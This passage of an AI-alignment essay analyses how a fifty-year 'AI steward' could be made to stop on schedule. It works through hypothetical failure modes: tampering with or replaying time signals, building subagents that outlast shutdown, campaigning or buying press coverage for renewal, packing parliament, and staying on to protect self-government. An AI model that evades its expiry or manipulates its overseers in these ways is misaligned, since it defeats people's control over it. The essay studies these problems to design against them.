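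By Arbital's own account, the repaired objective still permits harmful plans. Flooding the workshop would fill the cauldron with a probability above 0.95, and so would a plan that fills it by noon and destroys the world after 1 pm. Limits on the main goal may also fail to limit the system's subprocesses. A subprocess that tries to make memory use as efficient as possible has an open-ended goal, whatever the whole system is for. Arbital's *Limited AGI* therefore calls for an AI that tries to do only a bounded amount "at every level of internal organization", which would apply to every part of the steward's software, not just the line that defines its score.

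The obvious way to exclude the flooded workshop is to charge the AI for its side effects. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a talk he gave at Stanford, Yudkowsky works through some attempts. One counts how many parts of the AI's model of the world an action disturbs. This seems to work until the AI learns about gravity and concludes that everything it does disturbs everything else, after which every action carries the same charge. A better attempt compares the world after an action a with the world after doing nothing, written ∅, and adds up the differences:

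Impact(a) = Σᵢ |xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(∅)|

where each xᵢ is some measurable feature of the world. An AI that minimises this sum while curing cancer has a reason to make sure the patients die anyway, so that the mortality figures stay where they were. In a chaotic system such as the weather, all the air molecules will end up somewhere different whatever the AI does, so it may as well rearrange them to suit itself. It might also try to make everything it could reach look as though it had done nothing.

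An end date also makes it harder to discourage careless side effects. Designers would most want to penalize the steward for effects after T, because its score doesn't otherwise count them. But a penalty for effects in year 60 would make year 60 count, which would restore the interest in the future that the end date was supposed to remove. The steward would then have a reason to make year 60 go much as it would have gone without any steward, perhaps by closing the hospitals it had built, and it might stay on to make sure.

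Small jobs are easier to bound. *Task AGI* contrasts an AI that does limited jobs for a user with a "Sovereign", which acts broadly on its own authority. The task AI can ask its user questions before and during a job, and needs only as much power as the job requires. A fifty-year mandate to govern is much closer to the Sovereign. Designers could split the mandate into thousands of short jobs that people approve one at a time, and each job would have a better chance of really ending. But the people approving the jobs would then be governing, which may remove the main benefit for anyone who wanted an AI steward because people govern badly.

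### How the steward knows the date

The steward also needs a way to tell when the end date has arrived, and the simplest is a clock in its own hardware. Suppose the designers write that each good year earns a point as long as the internal clock reads year 50 or earlier. The steward can then earn points forever by holding the clock at year 49. It can do this while knowing the actual year, because the objective refers only to the clock.

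Designers can avoid this by writing the objective in terms of the real date and treating the clock only as evidence of that date. The steward would then gain nothing by changing the clock. It would even have a reason to keep the clock accurate, because it needs to know which years count. Preserving its objective would therefore include preserving the timekeeping that the objective relies on.

But a steward that relies on evidence about the date can never be quite certain of it. On what looks like the last night of year 50, suppose it gives one chance in a thousand to the possibility that its clock is a full year fast. At the earlier figure of 0.3 points for each year in charge, another year of governing is worth

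0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003 points

to it, and stopping is worth nothing. So it stays on. A year later it repeats the calculation with a smaller chance, since the clock would now have to be two years fast, but the answer is still above zero. A fixed-term steward that was supposed to be indifferent at T turns out to prefer staying, and the only cause is ordinary doubt about the date.

A penalty for overrunning would outweigh the steward's doubt about whether its term is over. Suppose the steward loses 1 point for each year it governs after T, and let p be its probability that the term has ended. Another year in charge is then worth 0.3(1 − p) − p points, which is negative once p exceeds about 0.23. With any reasonably accurate clock, p passes that level almost as soon as the term ends, or slightly before. The objective now depends on something after T, which is whether the steward is still governing.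 This is a much smaller exception to the time limit than caring about how year 51 goes, because the steward can lose points after T but can't earn any.

A ruler might interpret even the phrase "fifty years". Governments have reformed their calendars before, and a steward in charge of a government could lengthen the year. A count of 1,577,880,000 seconds leaves less room for interpretation, although it still depends on whoever does the counting.

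The alternative to trusting the steward's own estimate is a signal from outside. In one design, people launch a space probe years before they switch the AI on, and the probe broadcasts the current time with a digital signature. The probe signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The AI's hardware accepts only correctly signed times. If the mathematics behind the signature is sound, even a very capable AI can't forge a signed time without the secret key.

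The steward can still block messages. If its points keep counting until it receives a signed time later than T, it gains by unplugging the antenna. Designers should therefore make the steward's authority lapse each day unless a fresh message shows that T has not yet come. The steward would then have a reason to keep the probe working. It might also record the messages of year 49 and replay them to its own receiver, because a signature proves who sent a message but not when. To prevent this, the receiver can send the probe a new random number each day and require the probe to sign that number together with the time, since an old recording can't contain the signature of a number chosen after it was made.

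The signature protects the message but not the receiver that checks it. A steward that could replace the receiver's public key could build its own transmitter and send any date it chose. It could also fake the date by catching the probe. For an AI that runs for a single day, a probe with ten years' start is probably out of reach, and becoming capable enough to catch it would take the whole day. A steward with fifty years and a space programme would have a much better chance. The receiver has to be kept where the steward can't access it, by people who can withdraw the steward's authority when the signal lapses.

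Several clocks under separate control would be harder to corrupt than one, but the designers have to decide what happens when the clocks disagree. With five clocks, the designers could end the mandate as soon as any clock passes T. The steward would then have to corrupt all five to overstay, but a single fault or enemy could end the term early. If they wait for a majority, it takes three faults to end the term early, but the steward has to corrupt only three clocks to overstay. Which rule is better depends on whether people are more afraid of losing the steward too soon or too late, and a society that built the steward to get through a dangerous period may be afraid of both.

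### Copies, delegates and successors

When Mickey tries to stop the broom, he finds many more brooms carrying water. In MIRI's account of the scene, Yudkowsky explains that the broom built other agents because they make it slightly more likely that the cauldron will be full even if something happens to the original. The broom needs no urge to reproduce. An off switch that works on the original leaves the others running.

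Telling the broom to suspend itself doesn't guarantee that the work ends either. The designers might award a point for a full cauldron while the suspend button is off and a point for suspension while it is on. MIRI points out that the broom could meet the technical definition of suspension but leave a child agent to keep filling the cauldron. With the cauldron full and itself suspended, the broom would earn the point even if it were wrong about whether the button was on.

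The fifty-year steward gains nothing from having successors after T, but it has good reason to build them before then. If it expects to lose 30 points when people stop it at the end of year 20, it can protect most of those points by spreading its work over helpers that would carry on without it. It will need helpers anyway to run the grain stores and the water supply. Giving each helper an end date takes a little effort and gains the steward nothing, so it won't do so unless somebody requires it. The helpers may then outlast the mandate even though nobody, including the steward, wanted them to.

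The steward would have some reason to restrain its helpers. Arbital suggests that a generic agent would want to build limitation into any subordinate whose goals didn't quite match its own. A steward that created an overambitious grain manager might lose good years as a result. But this gives the steward a reason to ensure its helpers behave well only until T. A helper that will begin to cause trouble in year 55 doesn't affect the steward's objective.

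A satisficing rule does not prevent this, because it applies to the steward's choice of plan and not to what the plan creates. Suppose the rule is to accept any plan that makes the disease extinct by T with a probability of at least 0.95. One plan is to write a second program that maximises the probability of the disease's extinction, give it a budget and leave it alone. If that program would reach 0.9999, the plan is acceptable. It may be the easiest acceptable plan to find, since "get something powerful to do it" is short to describe and requires few decisions from the satisficer. The result is a maximiser, which the satisficing rule was supposed to replace, possibly with no end date.

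So the definition of stopping has to reach further than the steward's own program. In Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, the definition of shutdown explicitly includes "any subagents". Their model separates things that are easy to run together. The AI makes an early decision, D₁. A person then makes a request, H, where H = 0 means "shut down". The AI makes a later decision, D₂, about whether to obey, and the outcome S records whether shutdown actually happens. S equals 0 only if the AI and all its subagents have stopped. An agent may therefore decide to obey at D₂ and still fail to shut down, because at D₁ it created subagents that nobody can stop. They call an agent obedient if

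P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The "do" means that we imagine someone setting the request to "shut down", regardless of what would normally cause it, and ask how likely everything is to stop.

For a scheduled expiry, the date can replace the request. The condition then constrains the steward from year 1, even though it only mentions the end. A steward that plans to be obedient at T can't build a grain manager in year 10 that it would be unable to stop in year 50. This is much better than a rule that only tells the steward to halt on the last day, because the steward could spend forty-nine years building such systems and still follow that rule.

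An AI that is indifferent to being stopped may still fail this test. One of the best-known proposals pays the AI a compensating reward so that it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. Both MIRI talks explain that, until the button is pressed, such an AI behaves as though it never will be. It won't tamper with the button, but it may delete the code connected to it as useless, or build subagents that ignore it. Carey and Everitt show that, under certain conditions, a variant called causal indifference avoids building such subagents by making the AI plan for both requests while disregarding its own influence on which one it receives. A steward that must be ready for T needs at least this much built-in preparation.

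The word "subagents" still needs a definition, and this is the hardest part of the specification to write. A rule that covers only programs identical to the steward is far too narrow. A copy with one number changed, a compressed copy, or a copy with a little further training computes a slightly different function, so the steward could keep a thousand of them. Defining a subagent as anything that would not exist without the steward is far too broad, since after fifty years this would include bridges, the school curriculum and many of the children. A payments system that runs on a timetable, a newly trained AI with similar goals, and a human official who follows the steward's written instructions for years 51 to 100 all fall between these two definitions.

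A definition based on authority might be the most workable. Anything that acts with powers the steward granted would lose those powers at T, whether it is a copy, a new system or a person. Similarly, a power of attorney normally lapses when the person who gave it dies, and a web browser rejects a website's security certificate if the issuer's own certificate has expired. If the steward could issue only credentials that expired by T, a grain manager still running in year 51 could no longer open the warehouses. Officials would know what to do with the successors they had identified, but people would still have to search for hidden systems that escaped the rule by relying on stolen passwords or sympathetic officials.

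A sudden loss of all these powers could itself be a disaster. Carey and Everitt note that "just pull the plug" suits simple systems, but that switching off an AI that runs an electricity network may be dangerous. Ideally, they write, the agent would end its influence on the world and responsibly return control to its user when it shuts down. The steward can hardly end its influence altogether, since its laws and buildings will go on affecting people, but it can hand over the network, the passwords and a working staff. Stopping therefore has to begin well before T and finish by T, so the specification needs to describe a handover as well as a halt.

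### What a sound specification would contain

Carey and Everitt also offer an algorithm that keeps requirements like these out of the score. The agent maximises its ordinary reward, but may choose only among plans that are obedient and cautious and that keep the human overseer vigilant. A vigilant overseer asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent carry on would be worse. A plan is cautious if shutting the agent down would not be expected to leave people below a neutral level of welfare. Without the caution requirement, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because even a perfectly vigilant overseer would then have to let it continue.

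Vigilance remains essential for early shutdown, but a scheduled expiry can do without it, since the date is already set. A specification for the steward might then tell it to accept any plan for which

- the expected number of good years up to T is at least 40;
- with probability at least 0.999, the steward and everything acting on its authority have handed over and stopped by T, according to clocks outside its control;
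- the expected condition of the world after the handover is no worse than a level that people have set in advance.

The figure of 0.999 falls short of the obedience condition, which requires a probability of exactly 1. A plan can meet that condition in a small mathematical model, but by Cromwell's rule an AI in the real world could never establish that any of its plans did. The designers therefore have to choose a lower figure, and 0.999 allows a one in a thousand chance that part of the steward never leaves. They also have to avoid asking the steward to make the probability as high as it can, because an AI that maximises the certainty of its own ending has as much reason to keep working as the broom. Other proposals, which give the AI a positive goal of being shut down, face a similar danger.

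Even a plan that met all three conditions might do something appalling in year 12, so the designers would need further prohibitions, and the same limits would have to apply to the steward's internal processes. Nobody can yet write the conditions in a form a machine could apply. Yudkowsky said in his talk that nobody had a utility function for "do nothing", and Carey and Everitt still found in 2023 that the definition of shutdown had received only limited attention. Obedience requires only a grasp of what shutdown is, but caution requires a theory of human values, because somebody has to say what counts as leaving people worse off. Caution also requires the steward to consider what the world will be like after it has gone, and a strictly time-bounded objective gives that no weight.

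## When would the AI try to have its mandate renewed?

People who give a steward fifty years will probably want the option of giving it fifty more, since it may have governed well and the danger that led them to install it may remain. Whether the steward would try to get a second term depends on how its objective refers to time, a detail designers could easily overlook.

The fifty-year sum is a fixed-date objective. It counts years 1 to 50, whoever governs in them, so a second term adds nothing to it. But designers might prefer to judge the steward on its own record, as voters judge a politician, and write

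U = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_L

where L is the last year of its mandate, however long that proves to be. This is an in-office objective. If the steward serves exactly one term, L is 50 and the two objectives give the same score. If people renew the mandate, the in-office score can rise by another 50 points and the fixed-date score can't rise at all.

The objectives also reward different choices during the first term. Suppose that by the end of year 20 people have learned to govern better than the steward, so that a year has a 0.95 probability of being good under them and 0.9 under the steward. With the fixed-date objective, the steward gains 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 expected points over the remaining 30 years by leaving early. With the in-office objective, it loses 0.9 × 30 = 27 expected points, because years under anyone else score nothing.

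### What a further term is worth

Suppose people vote on renewal every fifty years and say yes with probability q each time, independently of earlier votes. Suppose also that every year under the steward is certain to be good. Let E be the number of points an in-office steward expects at the start of a term. It gets 50 from the term itself, and with probability q it then starts another term with the same prospects. So

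E = 50 + qE

E = 50 / (1 − q)

An even chance at each vote gives the steward an expected 100 years in office. A chance of 0.9 gives it 500.

The steward would give up a lot for those extra 400 years. Suppose it can raise q from 0.5 to 0.9 by campaigning for c years of each term, and scores nothing in those years because it neglects its work. It then expects (50 − c)/(1 − 0.9) = 10(50 − c) points, which is more than the 100 it expects without campaigning whenever c is below 40. It would therefore be willing to campaign for almost 40 of every 50 years. If a single campaign could fix q at 0.9 for good, the steward would sacrifice its whole first term, because it would still expect 0.9 × 500 = 450 points afterwards. Voters might well throw out a steward that neglected them so badly, so it would have to find subtler methods, but it would have just as much to gain from them.

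The steward gains more from raising its chance of renewal, q, when it is already popular. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.51 adds about two years to its expected time in office, while raising q from 0.9 to 0.91 adds about 56 years.

Discounting reduces these figures sharply. If the steward multiplies each year's value by 0.99 for every year of delay, improving the odds from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth about 30 points instead of 400. If the constitution allowed only one renewal, the steward would expect 50 + 50q years, and the same improvement would be worth only 20 even without discounting. But abolishing that limit would give a steward with a 0.9 chance at every vote another 405 expected years, so it would have a strong reason to campaign against the limit.

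### A horizon that moves

Goertzel's AI Nanny has to cede control of the world "within 200 years". A system that reread this instruction every morning and counted from that day would have a moving horizon, always 200 years away.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent of this kind, which plans only N steps ahead but keeps acting forever. The paper presents the limit as a safety feature, since the agent never develops new capabilities whose benefits would take more than N steps to arrive. This is reassuring if N is small, but a steward that always cares about the next fifty years has plenty of time to benefit from new capabilities, and it never reaches the end of the period it cares about.

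Here is what a second fifty-year term is worth to each steward, at one point for each year in charge:

| When the steward considers it | Fixed-date objective | In-office objective | Moving horizon of 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| End of year 10 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| End of year 25 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| End of year 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

On its first day, the moving-horizon steward has no more reason to seek a second term than the fixed-date steward, but by its last day it has as much reason as the in-office steward. This happens even though its objective hasn't changed and it has learned nothing new. If its designers ask in year 1 whether it objects to the end date, it can honestly answer no, but they can't use that answer to predict whether it will object in year 50.

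Economists call this time inconsistency. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced it to how people weight future events. The weight might depend on the date. If Strotz looks forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, the event has the same weight whichever day he thinks about it. Or the weight might depend on how far off the event is, and then it changes as the day approaches. Strotz proved that weights of this second kind leave plans intact only if they shrink by the same percentage for each extra day of delay.

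Other ways of discounting future rewards can also cause preference reversals. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t. On Monday, it prefers a reward of 30 on Wednesday to a reward of 16 on Tuesday, because 30/3 is more than 16/2. On Tuesday, it takes the 16, because 16 is more than 30/2.

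Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a general test that covers end dates as well. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent in year k gives to year t. The agent keeps to its plans in every possible environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every year t from k onwards

The condition allows the passage of time to scale all the remaining weights by the same factor, but not to change their proportions. The fixed-date objective meets it with α(k) = 1, since year 30 always has a weight of 1 and year 51 always has a weight of 0. The moving horizon fails it because the steward gives year 51 a weight of 0 in year 1 and a weight of 1 in year 2, and multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0.

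For this reason, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its theoretical agent a fixed lifetime and adds in brackets that "presumably the agent is then retired".

A steward can be consistent and still be unwilling to leave. The in-office steward, for example, wants a second term throughout its first, so it never reverses a plan.

### An agent that foresees its own reversal

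A moving-horizon steward might not realise that it will change its mind. Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly such an agent can do. Theirs cares only about the present step and the next. It can collect only one reward, which is worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. It always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An agent that discounts at a constant rate of 0.9 waits two steps and takes the 3/4.

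A handover could be put off forever in the same way. Suppose the steward were scored only on a bonus for an orderly handover, which grew slightly each year as the preparations improved. With a fifty-year moving horizon, the best handover date would always be 49 years away.

Strotz thinks an agent that foresees its reversal has two reasonable strategies, and the first is to commit itself in advance. He opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which the hero asks to be tied up, and tied tighter if he begs for release. The steward has a similar reason to bind itself. At the end of year 40, a second term is worth 40 points to it, so it would give up 3 good years to raise its chance of renewal by 0.1. The steward in year 1 would lose those 3 years and gain nothing it cares about, so it would give up as many as 3 points to make renewal impossible. Designers could use its help at that stage with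 outside clocks and expiring credentials, as long as these could withstand the same steward forty years later, when it would know how they worked and want to break them.

The steward might also rewrite its objective. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AI could stop its weights from shifting by adding the time since the rewrite to each delay. The AI would then always use the weights it had when it made the change. A moving-horizon steward that did this on its first day would turn its objective into the fixed-date sum its designers presumably wanted. If it waited until the end of year 10, it would fix the end date at year 60.

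It might not get the chance, though, because its designers might have blocked changes to its goals, as Goertzel does with the nanny. The block would preserve the moving horizon along with everything else. Miller and Yampolskiy add that an AI could instead constrain its later self by reducing that self's intelligence or resources, or by corrupting the information it receives. This would be bad for people living under a steward, since the weakened later self would still be governing them.

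Strotz's second strategy is to choose the best plan among those that later selves will follow. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) describes the result as second-best, because the agent can't carry out the plan that looks best today. Lattimore and Hutter find this second-best plan by treating the agent's later selves as opponents in a game. In one of their examples, an agent takes an immediate reward worth 8 by its present weights. Waiting could bring 9, but the agent's next self would choose a different branch, worth only 5 by those same weights.

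In theory, foresight of this kind would stop the steward from endlessly putting off the handover bonus. In the two-step example, the two stable patterns are collecting on odd-numbered steps and collecting on even-numbered steps. The same reasoning with a fifty-year horizon gives fifty stable patterns, each with a handover date every fifty years, and the theory doesn't determine which one the steward's successive selves would adopt. But a real steward would also earn points for governing. Its self at the end of year 50 gains by staying on, whatever the later selves do, so foresight gives it no reason to leave.

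### Earning a renewal and arranging one

A steward can raise q, its chance of renewal, by building clinics or by taking over the newspapers, so its in-office objective gives it the same reason to do either. People hope that a renewal vote will encourage it to build clinics, but they also have to hope that its good character will stop it from taking over the newspapers.

If the chance of renewal is even, a further term is worth 100 points, so each percentage point added to the chance of renewal at the next vote is worth 1 point. Suppose the steward has some spare money. Spending it on clinics would add 1 point to its score for the present term and 2 percentage points to its chance of renewal, for a total of 3 points. Spending it on favourable news coverage would not improve health but would add 5 percentage points to its chance of renewal, for a total of 5 points, so the steward would buy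 the coverage. If the press were independent enough that the same money added only 2 percentage points, the steward would choose the clinics. A fixed-date steward would choose the clinics in both cases, since they are worth 1 point to it and the coverage is worth nothing.

Much of the influence would be hard to classify. Without lying to anyone, the steward might time its best projects for year 49, or let the civil service forget how to run the country on its own. By the end of year 50, everyone under fifty will have grown up with the steward's schools and appointments, and they will judge its record partly by standards it taught them.

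*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) studies a related problem, in which an AI learns its goal from people while already acting on what it has learned. Their feedback then becomes something the AI can optimise. The paper calls a learning process "unriggable" if the AI can't push it towards a goal the AI prefers, and "uninfluenceable" if the result depends only on the environment and is outside the AI's control. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

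A renewal vote is unlikely to meet either standard. If people vote on how well the steward has governed, it can influence the vote by governing well, as they intended. A lottery would be uninfluenceable, but it would renew a bad steward as readily as a good one. If people tied renewal to an outside fact, such as whether the original danger still exists, the steward would gain by prolonging the danger, and it would probably be in charge of responding to it.

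### Scoring by calendar date

The simplest repair is to give the steward the fixed-date objective. Renewal then has no value to it, regardless of how the vote works or who takes part. A steward that also cared how the world fared after T might still seek a second term, but the plain sum gives no weight to what happens after T.

A fixed-date steward does have a reason to influence votes held before T, because it can still lose points by leaving early. People might accept this in return for the chance to remove a bad steward.

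Training would also have to distinguish the fixed-date objective from the in-office one. In some practice runs, people would have to replace the steward early, and the score would still have to include the years under its replacement.

The date also has to stay fixed. A nervous government might extend it by one year every year so that fifty years always remained. The steward would have no reason to lobby for these extensions, but after each one it would plan a year further ahead, so the government would in effect have given it a moving horizon.

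### The same score either way

If designers want to keep the in-office objective, they can compensate the steward for losing the vote, just as an agent can be compensated more generally for being shut down. The compensation has to equal the value the steward expects from winning. If the constitution allows only one renewal, a second term is worth 50 points, so the steward should receive 50 points if it loses. If it received only 40, it would still want to win, while 60 would make it want to lose, and it might govern badly in year 49 to make sure it did.

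With an unlimited number of renewals the payment can't be set at all, unless the steward discounts the future. Suppose it expects E points at the start of each term and receives E if it loses the vote. Then

E = 50 + qE + (1 − q)E = 50 + E

which no finite number satisfies. The promise of a payment at the next vote makes winning this one more valuable, so this payment has to rise, and so on without limit.

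*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an agent that plans as if it had no end date. The design uses two models of the world. In the first, which describes what really happens, the agent stops acting after a time limit T_max or when somebody presses a stop button. The agent chooses its actions with the second model, which leaves out both the limit and the button's effect, so it has no direct reason to prevent the stop. If an AI steward with a 50-year term were built this way, it wouldn't campaign for a second term, because in its plans it still governs in year 51 whatever the voters decide. But it would also spend years 45 to 50 on projects for a second term it won't serve, and it would make no preparations for leaving.

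The AI would still have some indirect reasons to act in ways that lead to its renewal. The paper describes an agent that wants people to make paperclips and considers threatening to kill them if they refuse. Its threats work better if it first blocks access to the stop button, so it may do that even though it has no objection to being stopped. Similarly, if a steward's renewal depended on a hostile parliament that kept cutting its budget, the steward might fill the seats with its supporters to protect the budget, and they would then vote to renew it.

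### A new objective after the decision

Designers could also leave the second term out of the objective. People would then decide on renewal at T and write a new objective for years 51 to 100 only if they say yes.

If a steward's present objective extends past T, this repair may only lead it to try to influence the drafting of the new objective instead of the vote. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that an agent's current values give it a reason to manipulate the choice of its future values. An in-office steward that expected to go on being scored by its old standard would want a new objective that served that standard, and it would have fifty years to win over the people who would write it. Armstrong gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem. The fixed-date steward avoids it too, because nothing the new objective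 could bring about in year 51 affects its score. The repair therefore depends on scoring by calendar date, and it adds a way for people to keep a good steward without having promised it anything.

If people installed the new objective at the end of year 48, the steward would resist the change to protect its score for the last two years. They should wait until its authority has lapsed and that score is complete, then switch it off, decide whether to renew its mandate, write the new objective and start it again. Each term would then have a separately written objective, much as in a series of short-lived agents.

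Somebody else would have to run the country in the meantime, and the drafters would have to work without the adviser that knew most about the job. They could consult the steward before it stopped running at T. A fixed-date steward would have no reason to mislead them about the second term, but it would also have no reason to put effort into its advice.

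## Does caring about what happens afterwards defeat the end date?

A steward that gives no weight to anything after T gains nothing by staying on, but it also has no reason to leave anything behind for the people who take over. Making it care how those people fare would give it a reason, but it may then conclude that they would fare better if it stayed.

### Using everything up by the last day

Suppose a steward manages a stock of 100 units of timber, which grows by 10 per cent a year. Its term lasts three years, and it earns 1 point for each unit it spends on the public. Spending the whole stock in year 1 earns 100 points, waiting until year 2 earns 110, and waiting until year 3 earns 121. So the steward spends nothing in years 1 and 2, then spends all 121 units in year 3 and hands over an empty store.

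For the first two years this looks like prudence, and an inspector who saw the growing reserve in year 2 might well conclude that the steward was saving for its successors. The steward might even go beyond emptying the store. If lenders would accept repayment in year 4, it would borrow as much as it could in year 3, because the loan would raise its score and repayment would come too late to lower it.

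The fifty-year steward has similar reasons to run things down. If doctors take ten years to train, a student who starts after year 40 costs money and qualifies too late to affect the score. A bridge that will stand until the end of year 50 needs no repairs in year 49.

Small trained systems have behaved in much the same way. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes simulated agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, some of which received the remaining time as an input. One puzzle has two rooms, and the agent earns nothing by waiting in the first. Jumping to the second earns 1 point, but the agent can't leave and loses 1 point for every further step there. An agent with the time input can learn to wait until the last step and then jump, so the puzzle ends before it loses any points. In another test, a one-legged robot had to travel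 as far as possible. The version with the time input hopped along efficiently and then threw itself forward at the end, which the paper calls a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

A deadline can also make risks worth taking. In a third task, a car is stuck in a queue and earns a reward only if it reaches the exit in time. Waiting moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. Suppose the car is one place from the exit and stays where it is if it neither advances nor crashes. With two moves left, it should wait first and overtake only if waiting fails. This succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, against 0.88 if it overtakes at once. With one move left, it should overtake. The agent that knew the time learned to adjust its risks in this way. These systems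 were very simple, but nobody had taught them to neglect what came after the deadline.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that an AI whose goals match ours does best with a horizon as long as the one people would endorse on reflection. As designers shorten that horizon, the AI at first becomes more destructive, because it uses up more resources for near-term prosperity. The danger falls again only when the horizon is so short that the AI no longer looks far enough ahead to do much damage. How short that is depends on the AI's capability, and Demski thinks a very capable one might do a lot of harm within hours. A fifty-year horizon is surely too long to reduce the danger in this way.

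### Putting a value on what is left

Designers can discourage depletion by adding a terminal value, a score for the state of the world at the end date. Suppose the timber steward also earns w points for each unit left in the store at the end of year 3. If w is 0.99, it still spends all 121 units. If w is 1.01, it spends nothing and leaves all 121, so the public gets no timber for the whole term. The switch is abrupt because every unit counts the same.

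A terminal value per unit that falls as the store fills up works better. If the first 60 units left are worth 2 points each and each further unit is worth half a point, the steward leaves 60 and spends 61. But the designers had to know in advance that 60 was the right number. For the fifty-year steward, they would have to estimate sensible reserves of everything people will need in year 51.

Pardo and colleagues tested a terminal value that the agent works out for itself. They were interested in tasks that ought to go on indefinitely but that trainers cut into short episodes for convenience. At each cut, they added the agent's own estimate of what its final situation was worth:

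value = rewards up to T + γ^(T − t) × v(S_T)

Here t is the present step, γ is the discount factor, and v(S_T) is the estimated value of the state at T. The one-legged robot no longer dived. Though trained in episodes of only 200 steps, it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

However, the method works by making the deadline irrelevant. The term v(S_T) stands for the rewards the agent would collect if it kept acting after T. A steward with this kind of terminal value would keep the country in excellent order for the steward's own next term. Designers instead need an estimate of what the country is worth when someone else runs it, which is much harder to obtain because the steward gets no experience of what happens in its absence.

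### Comparing two futures

Now suppose the steward cares directly about the future after T. It estimates that this future is worth 105 points if it stays and 100 if it leaves, and that resisting its expiry would subtract 2 points. Staying is therefore worth 103 points, so it stays. The concern for later generations that kept it from emptying the stores also makes it refuse to leave.

The steward may not have to stay to shape what happens afterwards. Suppose that in year 50 it could write a constitution that nobody can amend, and that doing so would lose half a point but raise the value of the future under human government to 104. Leaving would then be worth 103.5, slightly more than staying, so the steward would leave on time with its policies locked in. A copy or a delegate could serve the same purpose.

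The steward relies on its own estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose the two futures are equally good, but the steward's estimate of the difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. About a third of the time, it will believe that staying is more than 2 points better. Better forecasting would reduce random error, but the steward may also be biased, since it will judge both futures by the standards it used when governing.

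Designers can avoid this dilemma, though, by choosing how much the steward cares about what happens after T. Let λ be the number of points it gets for each point of value after T. It resists expiry when 5λ > 2, so when λ is above 0.4. If each unit left in the store adds 4 points of value after T, the steward prefers saving a unit to spending it when 4λ > 1, so when λ is above 0.25. With λ at 0.3, it saves for its successors and still expires on schedule.

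This gap exists only because the steward loses a fairly large amount by resisting. If it loses 1 point instead of 2, it resists whenever λ is above 0.2, and no value of λ gives both results. A steward that grows more capable over fifty years will probably lose less and less by resisting, and the more of the future it takes into account, the more it may think it could gain by staying. The designers would have to choose λ at the start without knowing how large that loss or gain would be. A small weight might be a sensible precaution, but it would be rash to depend on it.

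### Counting only the handover

Designers could score the condition of the world at T and nothing later, instead of asking the steward to care about the future. They might count full granaries, sound bridges, healthy people and trained officials. The steward then has a good reason to leave plenty behind, but it can't improve its score by governing in year 51, because the assessment is over. This keeps the main advantage of the fixed-date objective and prevents the worst of the depletion.

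The weakness is that the AI can neglect whatever the assessment leaves out. The hopping robot's finish was an excellent result because only distance counted at the deadline, not posture. A steward rewarded for stored grain might hand over full granaries and exhausted soil. Designers could add soil to the assessment, but no inspection on a single day can show some of the things people care about most, such as whether the courts will remain honest or whether the new government will cope with its first drought.

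They could replace the list with a forecast, made at T, of how people will fare on their own. This gives the steward no reason to stay, because the forecast assumes that it has gone, but it encourages the steward to shape the future before leaving. A constitution that nobody can amend might score very well, since it makes the future more predictable and closer to whatever the forecast rewards. Scoring the handover therefore does much more to stop the steward from overstaying than to stop it from making its policies outlast it.

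### Valuing self-government

People who want an end date usually want to govern themselves eventually, even if a machine would do it better. Designers could give the steward the same preference. Suppose self-government after T is worth 20 points in its own right, and the steward's continued rule would destroy it. Leaving is now worth 120 and staying is still worth 103, so the steward leaves. This solution is attractive because it brings the steward's reasons closer to people's own.

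But an agent that wants there to be as much self-government as possible may have a reason to suspend it. Suppose the steward thinks there is an even chance that a dictator will seize power 20 years after it leaves and rule for the rest of the century. If it leaves at T, it expects

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

years of self-government in the next hundred. If it could remove the danger by staying another ten years, it would expect 90. So it stays, in the name of self-government, and by year 60 it may have found some new danger. It could also claim to have left self-government intact by holding regular elections in which it chose the candidates.

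Designers might avoid this by making the steward care about how it treats people rather than about the total amount of self-government in the world. A steward that minded defying people's wishes, like the agent Thorstad describes, would not override people today to stop someone else from overriding them later. But its concern for self-government would then be a restriction on its own conduct.

### Stopping as a rule of conduct

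A person who refuses to lie tells no lies herself, but she doesn't usually try to minimise the number of lies in the world. A steward could treat stopping the same way, as something it must do whatever the consequences.

*Ethical Injunctions*, an early essay on this idea, proposes that an AI should carry out a controlled shutdown if it ever decides that fooling its programmers is the right thing to do. If it reaches that decision, its makers have probably got its goals wrong, however confident it is. The essay suggests that an AI that knew its goals were incomplete might keep this rule even while rewriting itself. The corresponding rule for a steward would be to treat any conclusion that it ought to stay past T as a sign of a fault, and to stop.

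Anthropic gives a similar reason in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. It wants Claude to be a good and wise agent, but it puts safety first, mainly because it worries that its efforts to give Claude good values will fail. If a steward could set aside its end date whenever it felt sure of its judgement, the date would not protect against a steward that was confidently wrong.

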